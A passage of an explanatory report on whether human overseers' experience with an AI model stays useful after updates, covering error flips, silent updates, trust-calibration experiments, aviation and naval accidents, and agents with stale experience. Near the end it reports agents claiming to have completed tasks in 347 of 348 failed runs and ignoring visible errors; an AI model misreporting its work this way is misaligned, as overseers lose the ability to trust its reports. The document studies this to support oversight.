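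For Llama, an ordinary single-run comparison showed 329 changes in either direction, and 83 of them (25%) failed this stricter test. The single runs also missed 179 (42%) of the 425 changes that the repeated runs found, so noise caused more missed changes than false ones.

The Llama update made answers reliably worse on about 10% of all the questions, and the Qwen update did so on 13%. If each of these questions counts as one correct answer lost, each update lost about 28% of the formerly correct answers. Sheng and Lu found 29% for both updates on the same benchmark with single runs, so the flips they counted weren't just noise.

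Cacioli's test was rather lenient. Its stated threshold for counting a question as changed was a shift of at least two correct answers in ten. When both versions get a question right half the time, chance alone produces a shift that large about half the time. Still, half of the Llama questions counted as changed had shifted by at least five answers in ten, which would rarely happen by chance.

Repeating the runs is an easy remedy. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that random variation in a model's answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions. An organisation with a few hundred test cases may therefore learn more about an update by running each one several times than by collecting more. Cacioli estimates that three runs per question are enough for a fairly reliable result.

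Coding agents' results also depend on the program that runs the model and on its settings. Li's data include two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the second with a newer version of that program and a higher reasoning setting. A list of failures from the first run would have covered only 74% of those in the second. For GPT-5.2, changing just the reasoning setting gave a figure of about 85%. These figures make the 75% for Opus 4.5 to 4.6 look less like the effect of a new model. If an overseer made her list from single runs and it covers 75% of a successor's errors, it may not have covered many more of the old version's errors.

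Errors can also change without an announced update. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on applying rules with chains of exceptions and repeated the tests some weeks later. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on one set of rules rose from 89.7% in March to 98.5% in April, though the model's name stayed the same. The paper attributes such shifts to silent changes by the developers, but random variation could explain part of them.

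### Errors that most models share

A successor may repeat an old error because the case is hard for every model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

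Agreement of this kind helps an overseer who remembers what a wrong answer looked like as well as where it occurred. The usefulness of the list of weak spots, however, depends on whether models fail on the same cases. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this for 15 recent models as a correlation, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated. On a mixture of easier benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families. On a harder benchmark, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38.

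A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, turns such a correlation into a number of shared errors. If the two models' error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation is ρ:

share of cases both get wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In the example, p₁ is 0.20 and p₂ is 0.15. A correlation of 0.40 gives 87 shared errors, so the list covers 58% of the successor's 150. At a correlation of 0.53, it covers 70%. With the correlations between families, it would cover 56% or 64%. The correlations come mostly from pairs of contemporary models, including large and small models of the same generation, so successive versions of one model may share more errors.

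Even so, the small gap between families is informative. Gorbett and colleagues found something similar when they used the internal activity of 15 open models to judge whether claims were true. Pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated, but barely changed how often both accepted the same false claim.

Much of an overseer's list therefore probably consists of cases that are hard for language models in general. Those cases would still apply after a switch to another company's model, but someone with experience of any other model would already know many of them. This is why the carry-over experiment described earlier included a group with that kind of experience.

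Some errors seem to be common to almost every model on the market. When Chen gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, every model failed on the same 17 problems.

Other errors hardly carry over. *Feedback Friction* (2025) compared the problems that Llama 3.3 and two Llama 4 models kept getting wrong after receiving feedback. In competition mathematics, all three missed 5 of the 14 problems that at least one missed. The shared portion was 6.9% for advanced science questions and 0.7% for five-digit multiplication. Requiring all three to fail makes the overlap look smaller than it would for two versions, but a list of the specific multiplications that Llama 3.3 got wrong would probably be almost useless for Llama 4. Knowing that the model is unreliable at long multiplication would be more useful, for as long as that remains true.

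### Whole kinds of error

Such lessons can also become outdated, especially over several model generations. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) repeated a 2024 test in which AI agents carried out office tasks such as sending emails and booking meetings. The best agent in 2024, which used GPT-4, completed 43% of the tasks. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had completed 98%, although corrections to the test account for some of the difference.

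The original study listed six main sources of error. The best 2026 models no longer failed to follow the required format for actions, overlooked free calendar slots or changed the wrong event, and they almost never used a wrong email address. These gains came partly from better models and partly from the researchers' change to how agents issue commands. The models still misinterpreted data and mishandled searches that return only five results at a time, but less often.

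An overseer who trained on GPT-4 and still checked every email address would now waste most of that effort. If she had also learned to check whether the agent had seen all the search results, that habit would still catch errors.

### From benchmark questions to an overseer's cases

None of these studies included an overseer. Most used benchmark questions, and the most detailed counts of flips come from small models. The studies also counted all errors equally, although a wrong drug dose matters more than a wrong quiz answer.

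The list of weak spots is also an idealisation. A benchmark contains the same questions every time, but a nurse or a programmer rarely sees the same case twice, so she has to group cases by features she can recognise. Her knowledge of the model's errors still applies after an update only if the errors stay within those groups.

Cacioli's results suggest that grouping questions by subject captures only part of the change. Llama 3.1 improved on economics, law and psychology but got worse at physics, while Qwen 3 got worse at law. An overseer could learn to watch for these shifts. But for both models, a question's subject was only weakly linked to how performance on it changed, so most of the change was within subjects. The questions that changed for Llama also had little to do with those that changed for Qwen, so experience with one family's update would have been poor preparation for the other's.

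New errors are also sparse when the negative flip rate is low. In the example with a 5% rate, the 800 cases that the overseer has good reason to trust include 40 new errors. If she checked those cases at random, she would find an average of one new error in every 20.

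## Whether overseers notice a change and how fast they adjust

How long an update misleads an overseer depends on how soon she realises the system has changed and how quickly she then revises her beliefs about it. She may take a while to notice the change if she would find a new error in one of every 20 cases where she trusts the system. She has about an even chance of checking 13 of those cases without finding an error, and when she does find one, she may put it down to bad luck.

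Developers don't always tell overseers when a model changes. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine companies that sell access to their AI models disclose about changes. All nine offer model names with a date or version number. But customers can also use a general name, which the company can redirect to a newer model, and only two of the nine publish a central list of which version each general name currently stands for. The name deepseek-chat has been in use since May 2024, but the model behind it has changed several times. DeepSeek did record upgrades in its changelog. Changes outside the model, such as new hidden instructions or a stricter safety filter, may not alter its name. A nurse who uses a model through her hospital's software depends on the hospital to tell her about any changes it hears of.

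### Spotting a different face-recognition model

If nobody announces an update, an overseer has to detect it from the outputs. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested whether people can do this. They recruited 252 people online to identify soldiers in American Civil War photographs. In each of eight trials, participants saw one photograph and a ranked list of similar faces found by a face-recognition model. They compared at least three of these faces with the photograph and marked any that showed the same person. The software randomly used an old or a new model in each trial, and participants weren't told which. From the second trial on, they also judged whether the model was the same as in the previous trial.

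The old model returned 378 faces on average and the new one only 20. In the researchers' own tests, the new model found 76% of the correct matches and the old one 54%. To help participants compare trials, the screen showed the number of results and the waiting time for both side by side. Even so, participants correctly judged whether the model had changed in only 49% of the 1,764 comparisons. They reported a change 57% of the time when the model had changed and 62% when it hadn't, so their answers were useless for detecting a change.

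This may be partly because almost every trial used a new photograph. A difficult photograph can make a good model look bad, and participants mostly went by how accurate the model had seemed, not by the waiting time or the number of results. An overseer's cases also keep changing, so she has the same problem. She might recognise the old version's usual behaviour better than the participants did, because she has worked with it for months and they had only a few minutes. But unlike them, she usually hasn't been asked to look for a change.

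Participants responded to the better model without recognising it. They rated its accuracy at 34 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 18 for the old model, and spent about 17 seconds less on each search. They also found 63% of the correct matches in its lists, compared with 56% in the old model's.

Mohanty and colleagues call this improvement marginal, but their comparison excludes matches that a model never listed. Multiplying these figures by the share of matches each model listed suggests that participants identified roughly 48% of all matches with the new model and 30% with the old one. If so, people can benefit a good deal from an update they haven't noticed. But someone still has to catch any new errors the update introduces. When a list contained no correct match, participants wrongly accepted about a quarter of the faces with either model.

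### Noticing a change without acting on it

Participants who believed that the model had switched worked about as carefully as the others. They made about as many comparisons, spent about as long on them, and scrolled through only two more results on average.

In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) studied a change that people could see. Crowdsourced participants made a series of decisions with advice and explanations from an AI model. Some judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, a subject most people know little about. Others judged whether borrowers would repay a loan, where most people have some idea of what matters. Halfway through, the model changed. Its new explanations differed from the old ones more for some groups than for others, but every group received the same recommendations.

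People noticed that the explanations had changed, whether or not they knew much about the subject. But there was no reliable evidence that the change affected how often they followed the advice. Failing to adjust wouldn't necessarily have been a mistake, because the advice didn't get worse. Still, the result suggests that visible signs of a new model don't automatically make people more careful.

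People's reported trust and satisfaction were more sensitive to the change. In the loan task, both rose when the new explanations fitted what people generally believe about loans, and fell when they fitted less well. An overseer who knows her field may therefore judge a successor partly by whether its reasons sound familiar. That could help her if the old model's reasoning was sound, but a successor can also give familiar reasons for a wrong answer.

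### Learning to correct for misleading confidence

People can adjust quickly when they find out right away whether the system was correct. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge an AI's answers over 50 trials. In each trial, participants watched coloured dots move for one second. The AI then said which colour had the most dots and how confident it was, and participants decided whether it was right. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. Participants learned the result after every decision and earned one cent for each correct judgment.

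The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence meant something different in each. The best confidence threshold for believing the AI was 50% in one group, 75% in a group whose AI was overconfident, and 25% in a group whose AI was underconfident. In the remaining group, the scale was reversed, so high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong.

| AI's confidence | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
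|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

After 50 trials, people with the overconfident or underconfident AI did as well as those with the standard one. This is encouraging for updates that shift a scale, as the second version of Epic's sepsis model did. The reversed scale was much harder. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of participants in that group still correctly judged no more than 60% of the AI's answers, compared with less than 15% of each other group.

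Li and Steyvers explain the difference with a simple model of learning. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the chance the person gives it of being right, then:

log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is the weight she gives to its confidence. After each result, she adjusts both in proportion to how wrong her estimate was. To correct for overconfidence, she mainly has to lower b. When the scale is reversed, w has to fall from positive through zero to negative. The people who learned the reversed scale reached an average w of −2.15. The others ended near zero, which means they had stopped using the confidence score as a guide to accuracy but had not learned to read it backwards.

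Conditions for learning were unusually good in this experiment. An AI that is wrong half the time makes about 25 errors in 50 trials, and participants learned of every one. A system that is wrong in 2% of cases would take about 1,250 cases to make as many errors, and an overseer would miss some of them. Participants also had no old version to unlearn. They began with just the everyday assumption that a confident answer is more likely to be right, yet many participants given the reversed scale couldn't replace that assumption.

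### Beliefs that move slowly or not at all

Other experiments found slower adjustment even with immediate feedback. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* found that expectations spill over between unrelated tasks. In it, 240 people worked with a simulated AI that was right 30% of the time about grammar, 60% about travel plans and 90% about pictures. Participants did ten trials of each task, saw the correct answer every time, and then estimated how likely the AI was to be right on the next trial.

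The researchers compared these estimates with a standard rule for learning from successes and failures. The rule treats a starting belief as if it came from a record of past cases. If p is the accuracy the person expects and S is the number of cases her belief is worth, then after c correct answers and f failures:

estimated accuracy = (S × p + c) ÷ (S + c + f)

Someone who expects 60% accuracy, and whose belief carries as much weight as ten observed cases, should lower her estimate to 6/11, or about 55%, after one failure. On average, participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction but only about half as much as they should have, which in this example would mean dropping to about 57%.

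*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a reanalysis of the same data, suggests that this average is misleading. After feedback, 67% of the estimates didn't change at all. When people did change their estimates, they moved about 95% as far as the rule prescribes. So the typical participant left her estimate alone most of the time and occasionally made a nearly full correction, rather than making a steady series of small ones.

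Some of those unchanged estimates probably come from people who changed their minds only slightly. Someone who thinks 60% should now be 58% may not bother to move the slider, and Biswas and colleagues can't distinguish this from learning nothing. But such small changes seem unlikely to explain all the unchanged estimates. Participants who never changed an estimate within any task saw results about as surprising as everyone else did, yet by the end of a task their estimates were off by 30 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for the rest.

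People were more likely to revise an estimate when the result was further from what they had expected. That should help an overseer notice an error in a system she thinks is nearly always right. But when results were equally surprising, people who already trusted the AI more were less likely to revise their estimates. An overseer who has had a good year with the old version trusts it a lot.

### Following an adviser that is always wrong

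Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people stop following bad advice and how much this depends on finding out that it was bad. Psychology students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong one with others. In the fifth, it disagreed with every student, and the researchers recorded whether it changed the student's mind.

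The first two experiments ended with a question the student was unsure about. In the third, the student had answered the last question correctly and with great confidence, so the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer.

| Fifth question | Student saw the correct answer after each conversation | Persuaded by an adviser that had been right four times | Persuaded by an adviser that had been wrong four times |
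|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Sure and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Sure and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no reliable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could be chance. When asked afterwards, students in the second experiment rated the bad adviser as wrong more often than the good one, so they had some idea that it made more mistakes, but they still followed it. Its general manner gave them little reason to stop, and the instructions had already warned them that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically.

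With feedback, students learned to distrust the bad adviser, but not fully. After the adviser had given four wrong answers in a row, it still persuaded 61% of them on a question they were unsure about. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, since the students were close to guessing. An overseer is least able to catch errors on the questions she knows least about, so distrust that weakens on those questions gives her little protection.

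When a good adviser argued for something false after its answers had proved correct four times, 67% of students gave up a correct answer they had been about 95% sure of. Among students who had the same adviser but never saw the correct answers, 38% did. A record of verified success therefore seems to have made a new error more persuasive. This may be the most important result for model updates, because an overseer's good experience with an old version might likewise make its successor's errors more persuasive.

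The students had only five short conversations, and the adviser was told to be as persuasive as possible. A normal system doesn't defend its mistakes this hard. In the third experiment, a plain one-line hint from an AI with a good record changed the minds of only 25% of students who received feedback, so much of the effect came from the conversation. An overseer who reads a risk score is probably safer in this respect than one who can ask the system to explain itself.

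Trust also tended to start high and fall as people saw evidence of errors. Jones and colleagues had expected it to start low and grow as the adviser proved reliable. If people trust a new system this much from the start, they could trust a successor highly without carrying over trust from the old version.

### Whether an announcement helps

Telling overseers about an update could ensure that they know about the change, but it might also make them trust the successor too soon. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, used news of an update to win back people's trust. Their 300 participants judged whether an AI had correctly identified shapes or animals. Half the pictures showed familiar things, such as a circle or a cat, and half showed things people couldn't identify, such as an invented shape or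 an obscure bird. The AI was right 80% of the time in the first ten trials, 20% in the next ten, and 80% again in the last ten.

Before the final ten trials, the AI gave some participants an apology, a denial of blame or a promise to do better. Others read that the AI's underlying model had been updated, then waited six seconds while the update supposedly took effect. The rest received no message.

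The update message restored trust most effectively. Average trust fell by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale when the AI became unreliable, and it recovered only partly among participants who received no message. At the end, participants who had read about an update trusted the AI about 0.7 points more than those who had received no message, although it had been equally accurate for both groups. They also trusted it more than people had in the first phase, when it was just as accurate.

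So news of an update can raise trust by more than the system's performance alone would. The experiment doesn't show whether trust rose before people had seen any improvement, because the researchers asked about trust only after the last ten trials. The message may instead have led people to pay more attention to correct answers or to forgive the earlier mistakes. It also acknowledged that trust had fallen and expressed hope that people could trust the AI again, unlike a neutral technical notice. The AI had in fact improved, and nobody tested the same message with an AI that stayed at 20%, which would show how long undeserved trust lasts.

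When participants couldn't identify a picture, they were more likely to accept the AI's answer if it had just been right about a familiar one, with odds about 1.6 times as high. An overseer can judge a successor the same way, by how it does on cases where she knows the answer. This is sensible if the update has changed accuracy similarly on easy and hard cases. But if the successor is better on easy cases and makes new errors on hard ones, she will become more confident in its answers to the hard cases, which she should be checking.

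An announcement without details may not help people understand what has changed, either. In a second study, Mohanty and colleagues spent two weeks following ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying people in old photographs. The site had added the new face-recognition model from their experiment and let users switch between it and the old one. Users knew that one model was new, but the researchers didn't tell them how it differed. Each user investigated ten photographs with both models and kept a diary.

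The users preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27, and using both for 19. Their explanations often conflicted. One user thought the new model was better at matching hairlines, eyes and ears, while another thought the old one was better at chins, hairstyles and eye colours. One saw little difference between the models, although the old one typically returned many times more faces. Some liked its long lists because a match might be hidden far down, while others gave up after the first 50 results.

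Users did find specific differences when they ran both models on the same photograph. One found that the new model didn't list a match the old one had ranked second, and another used the new model to find a known person whom the old one had missed. These observations are more useful than a general impression because they identify a case where the models differ. But ten photographs per user are too few to show a pattern, and users often couldn't confirm who was in the picture. Mohanty and colleagues suggest letting users try both models and share what they find. It would help an overseer even more if her employer or the developer added cases with known answers.

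### How long a correction takes

The learning rule from the belief experiment can give a rough idea of how long an overseer might rely on outdated trust. Suppose she has checked 202 cases of a type the old version handles well and found one error. Missing an error is 20 times as bad as spending the time to check a case, so checking every case is worthwhile once the chance of an error exceeds 5%. She estimates the chance at about 0.5%, so she checks only one case in 20, as a precaution.

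The successor gets 10% of these cases wrong. Nobody tells her about the update, and she simply adds each new check to her old record. After n checks, she has found about 0.1n new errors, so on average her estimate of the error rate is:

(1 + 0.1n) ÷ (202 + n)

This passes 5% after about 182 checks. She checks one case in 20, so that takes about 3,640 cases. By then, she has caught about 18 of the successor's errors, and about 346 have got through.

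Now suppose that she learns of the update and gives her old record only a tenth of its former weight. It then counts as 0.1 errors in 20.2 cases, and her estimate becomes:

(0.1 + 0.1n) ÷ (20.2 + n)

Her estimate passes 5% after only 19 checks, or about 380 cases. But if she keeps the full record and each check moves her estimate only half as far as the rule prescribes, as it did on average in the experiment, she needs about 530 cases.

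| How she treats the old record | Checks until her estimate passes 5% | Cases handled | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of its weight | 19 | 380 | 36 |
| Full weight | 182 | 3,640 | 346 |
| Full weight, and half-size corrections | about 530 | about 10,600 | about 1,000 |

The calculation of the overseer who needs 182 checks would be right if the error rate never changed, but the update changed it. If she kept a separate tally for the successor, she could notice the change much sooner. At the old error rate, she would find two or more errors in 19 checks only about once in 250 attempts, so two errors would be good evidence of a change. But she can start a new tally at the right time only if she knows when the version changed. This is a good reason to announce even a small update. The notice would be more useful if it said that earlier results may no longer apply, not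 just that the system is better.

Giving the old record less weight has little downside here if the update turns out to be harmless. If the successor still made errors in only 0.5% of these cases, chance errors would push her estimate above 5% roughly once in a hundred updates, and she would check some cases unnecessarily until it fell again. The discount applies only to how often she expects errors, so she can still use her knowledge of the task to decide which cases to check.

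An overseer also learns much faster about the cases she distrusts, because she checks all of them. The doctor in the hospital example used to find errors in about 5% of the predictions she checked for younger patients. The successor makes no errors among those patients. After 100 checks without finding an error, she would have strong evidence that the model had changed, since this would happen less than 1% of the time with the old version. But she might conclude that the whole model had improved and go on trusting its predictions for elderly patients, where all the new errors are.

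### Relearning time and release intervals

Whether these delays matter depends on the overseer's caseload and how long each version lasts. If she handles 20 cases of this type a day, she checks one of them. With the full record, she would need 182 working days, or almost nine months, to realise that she should be checking them all. Epic released the two versions of its sepsis model four years apart, so an overseer of that model would have had most of that time left to use what she had learned.

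A language model may last only six months, or about 125 working days. By then, her estimate would have reached only 4.1%, and the next version would arrive before she had changed her behaviour. Her record would contain 327 checks instead of 202, and if she kept adding to it, she would need more evidence from each new version to change her mind. An overseer whose corrections were half as large would need more than two years, which is longer than most language models now last.

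If she gave the old record a tenth of its weight, she would need 19 working days, or about four weeks. That is acceptable for a version that lasts a year, but it is almost half the life of one that lasts two months. Workers in the assembly-line game recovered within a single session partly because they saw the result of every round. An overseer can get closer to that by checking more cases for a while. If she checked one case in five after each update, she would make three extra checks a day and reach 19 checks after 95 cases, or about five working days.

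## Whether old experience can be worse than none

An overseer's old knowledge may be useless during the weeks she takes to adjust to a successor model. In that case she does about as well as a newcomer, and her employer has lost the value of her training. Negative transfer, in which old habits make her do worse than a newcomer, is more dangerous because organisations tend to give their riskiest work to their most experienced people.

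### How a habit becomes an error

Someone new to a control panel reads the labels, decides what to do and presses a button. After a few hundred repetitions, she reaches for the button automatically when she sees the panel and no longer reads the labels. The habit saves time and attention, but if someone rearranges the buttons, it can lead her to press the wrong one.

Besnard and Cacitti (2005), in *Interface Changes Causing Accidents*, give three conditions for negative transfer: the operator is experienced, the new system looks familiar, and its underlying structure has changed. Without experience, the operator has no habit to misapply. A system that looks unfamiliar doesn't trigger the habit, and if the structure hasn't changed, the habit is still correct.

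One example is a fatal accident at a steelworks, on a machine with swapped controls. A practised movement on such a machine has the wrong effect, and the operator may not realise this until the machine has moved.

To test the idea, Besnard and Cacitti trained 20 students on a control task until they had completed 108 cycles without error. The students then worked with either swapped keys or a wholly new interface. They made an average of 1.8 errors with the swapped keys and 0.3 with the new interface. Errors that would have been correct actions on the old interface averaged 0.89 with the swapped keys and 0.19 with the new interface.

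Old habits therefore directly explain about half of the gap between the two conditions (0.70 of 1.5 errors). Some of the other errors may have come from hesitation or overcorrecting, but the counts can't show this. The students had been told about the change, so knowing about it wasn't enough to prevent the errors.

A small change can be worse than a large one because it leaves the habit's trigger in place. Let h be the chance that an operator acts from habit and w the share of habitual actions that are now wrong:

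errors from habit = h × w

Suppose a manufacturer swaps two of ten equally used controls and leaves the panel looking the same. If the operator acts from habit 90% of the time, 18% of her actions will be wrong (0.9 × 0.2). She would be slower but safer on a completely new panel if she acted from habit there only 5% of the time. Even if 90% of her old movements were wrong on that panel, they would cause errors in only 4.5% of her actions (0.05 × 0.9).

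The experiment had no group of newcomers, so it can't show that experience was worse than no experience. The students with the new interface are the closest substitute, but they had practised the task itself. Complete beginners might have made more than 1.8 errors with the swapped keys, in which case the training would still have helped on balance.

### An Airbus captain in a Boeing 777

When an experienced operator has an accident on a new system, the cause can look like negative transfer. On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall while landing at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The captain flying it had 9,684 flight hours and had been an Airbus A320 captain since 2007, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. He had flown the 777 for only 33.5 hours with an instructor.

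The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the sequence in *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*. The aircraft was too high, so the captain selected an autopilot mode that he expected to make it descend faster. It began to climb instead, because the autopilot's target altitude was above the aircraft. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power to maintain a chosen speed, into HOLD mode, where it no longer controls speed.

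None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed. The levers stayed at idle for 70 seconds while the speed fell from 169 to 109 knots, below the target of 137, as NTSB investigator Roger Cox recounts in *Automation exceptions and flight path management*.

The captain told investigators that he had expected the autothrottle to maintain the speed even after he moved the levers by hand. He also expected it to add power if the aircraft became too slow, and he thought this worked much like an A320 protection called alpha floor. James Albright, who writes about flying, reproduces the relevant passages of the NTSB's full report in a case study.

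This looks like a belief carried over from the A320, but the NTSB did not list the captain's A320 experience among the probable causes or contributing factors. Its summary, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), blames his "faulty mental model" for the loss of speed control. The formal findings attribute his misunderstanding to the complexity of the 777's automation and to inadequate training and documentation.

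Other pilots' beliefs support this conclusion. The instructor had flown only the 767 and 777 for Asiana, and he also thought the autothrottle should have maintained the speed. Cox found that many other 777 pilots didn't know about the exception either. Albright quotes a board member's statement about a government test pilot with 500 hours in the 777 who was alarmed when a Boeing 787 with nearly the same logic behaved this way. The A320 may have made the captain's mistake feel natural, but pilots could make it without having flown one.

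The captain's handling of the controls makes a better case for negative transfer. Pilots trim an aircraft so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. If the aircraft then slows down, they feel a new force on the column, which warns them. The captain never trimmed after disconnecting the autopilot. He was already pulling with 15 to 20 pounds of force at the approach speed, so a few more pounds were easy to miss. *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports that NTSB investigator William Bramble thought the failure to trim might have come from the captain's time on the A320, which he had not trimmed by hand.

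The NTSB's summary has a different emphasis, saying that the captain would most likely have used trim better if he had flown the 777 by hand more often in training. Both explanations could be right, since pilots replace habits from an old aircraft by practicing in the new one. But the investigators had only one flight to study, and there were many other causes. The crew were tired, and the captain was making his first visual approach in a real 777 without electronic guidance on his descent path, as the NTSB's presentation *Operational Factors* notes.

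### Sailors on loan to the USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker in the Singapore Strait. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured, according to the NTSB summary published by PassageMaker, a boating magazine.

The collision began when a sailor who was shifting control of the engines accidentally transferred the steering to another station too. The helmsman thought the ship had lost its steering, though it was available throughout. According to ISHN, a workplace-safety magazine, the NTSB concluded that the mistake was possible only because the system was in a backup mode, which removed a safeguard against accidental transfers.

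Several of the sailors with control over the steering were on loan from another ship, the cruiser USS Antietam. The Navy found that the two ships' steering systems differed significantly and that the sailors had not been adequately trained to make up for the differences (quoted in Paradies, 2017). The case fits Besnard and Cacitti's conditions fairly well, because these sailors had steered a warship before and were now using different controls.

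But inadequate training on a new system differs from interference from an old one. A sailor who had never steered any ship could also have transferred the steering by mistake. To show negative transfer, investigators would need to identify an action that was wrong on the McCain but would have been right on the Antietam. The Navy also criticized the McCain's own crew. Nobody on the bridge, including the commanding officer, was properly trained to operate the console during a steering emergency, according to USNI News' *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report* (2017). The NTSB blamed a lack of effective Navy oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures.

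Accounts differ on how much preparation the borrowed sailors had. Air Force Times' *Sailors driving the McCain were not qualified to be on watch* reports that they had no training on the new system and never officially qualified to use it. But Ralph Soule, who compared the Navy and NTSB reports on his blog, notes that one of them had completed the formal requirements for two steering positions eight weeks before the collision. He adds that the commanding officer signed another borrowed sailor's qualification card on the day the sailor arrived, before the sailor had used the McCain's bridge equipment at sea.

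Old experience may have done harm less directly here, by making newly arrived sailors look ready. This is a guess, because the reports don't explain why the commander signed so quickly. If it is right, the commander's mistake resembled Boeing's assumption that pilots of the older 737 could handle a fault in the 737 MAX. An employer could make the same mistake by treating an overseer's good record with the old version as proof that she can supervise its successor.

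### AI agents with out-of-date experience

The clearest comparison between experience and no experience comes from AI agents. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Inkling, MiniMax-M3, Muse-Glimmer-30B and Qwen3.8-Flash. The agents used simple calendar, task-list and mail services, each with two versions that differed in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar listed an event's participants under "attendees" and the other under "guests". In the task list, priority 1 was the highest in one version and the lowest in the other.

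Two groups of agents first completed a task successfully on one version, then received a similar task on either the same version or the other one. A third group did only the final task. Nobody told the agents about the change, and the service accepted outdated requests as if they were correct. For example, an agent that entered people as "attendees" in the new calendar got the normal confirmation, but the calendar stored the event without participants.

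The table shows how often the agents completed the final task correctly. "Incomplete" documentation gave the allowed range of a number but not its meaning. A tool definition is the description of a tool's fields that an agent receives with the request.

| What the agent could find out | No experience | Experience of the same version | Experience of the other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete documentation | 63% | 100% | 23% |
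| New field or value in the documentation only | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| New field or value also in the tool definition | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| New meaning of a number in the documentation only | 88% | 100% | 42% |

The first row gives a carry-over score of (23 − 63) ÷ (100 − 63), or about −1.1, which means experience hurt slightly more after the change than it had helped before. In the other rows, newcomers already succeeded almost every time, so experience could help little or not at all before the change but could do a lot of harm afterwards.

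The newcomers' 63% partly reflects luck. Agents without experience or full documentation relied on common conventions, so they always succeeded when the service numbered January as month 1 but only 40% of the time when it numbered January as month 0. The agents with out-of-date experience always began with the old meaning, and those that succeeded had to correct themselves first.

Experience mainly stopped the agents from checking. When only the documentation gave the fields, every newcomer checked it before making a change. Agents with experience checked it first in at most 6% of runs, whether their experience was valid or out of date. Some copied the old field even though the tool definition they had been given listed the new one. One GLM agent noticed that the definition no longer listed a field but used it anyway because the tool had accepted it before. When the documentation was complete,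 the agent reported that it had done the task in 347 of the 348 failed runs with out-of-date experience.

More practice made the problem worse. On a set of fully documented changes, agents succeeded 46% of the time after one earlier task on the other version, 33% after three and 26% after ten. But one type of change caused no trouble. When the mail service changed who received a reply by default, agents with old experience always succeeded because they stated the recipients explicitly instead of relying on the default.

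### Remedies that failed and one that worked

Xu and colleagues tried adding different warnings and instructions to the final task, always with agents whose experience was out of date.

| Addition | Success with complete documentation | Success with incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 23% |
| Version number and update notice | 50% | Not tested |
| General instruction to read the documentation first | 29% | Not tested |
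| Same instruction placed next to the request | 99% | 25% |
| Instruction to check the stored result | 91% | 69% |

The update notice barely helped, much as Besnard and Cacitti's students still made errors after learning of the change. The general instruction to read the documentation made things worse. Agents followed it 98% of the time in the earlier task but only 4% in the final one. Reading the old documentation probably made them more certain that they knew the answer. Putting the instruction next to the request made every agent read the documentation, but this didn't help when the documentation lacked the answer.

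Checking the result was the most dependable remedy because it could reveal an error regardless of the agent's assumptions about the system, but it took two to three times as many model calls. Qwen3.8-Flash checked its results without being told to. In the tests with complete documentation and a tool definition that listed the fields, its first attempt followed the old version in 88% of runs, but it corrected itself every time. MiniMax-M3 never checked and succeeded in only 5% of runs.

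Agents don't always act on evidence of an error. In another test, the service automatically returned the stored result after every change, which raised success from 45% to 79%. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a result showing the error but did nothing about it.

The agents also copied good habits. When the researchers wrote the earlier task themselves and included a step that checked the result, agents succeeded 88% of the time, even though that history contained an outdated request. Without the checking step, they succeeded 58% of the time. Experience can therefore pass on a useful procedure along with a wrong fact. A training course for overseers could try to use this by having them check results even when they are confident, though nobody has shown that people would respond as these agents did.

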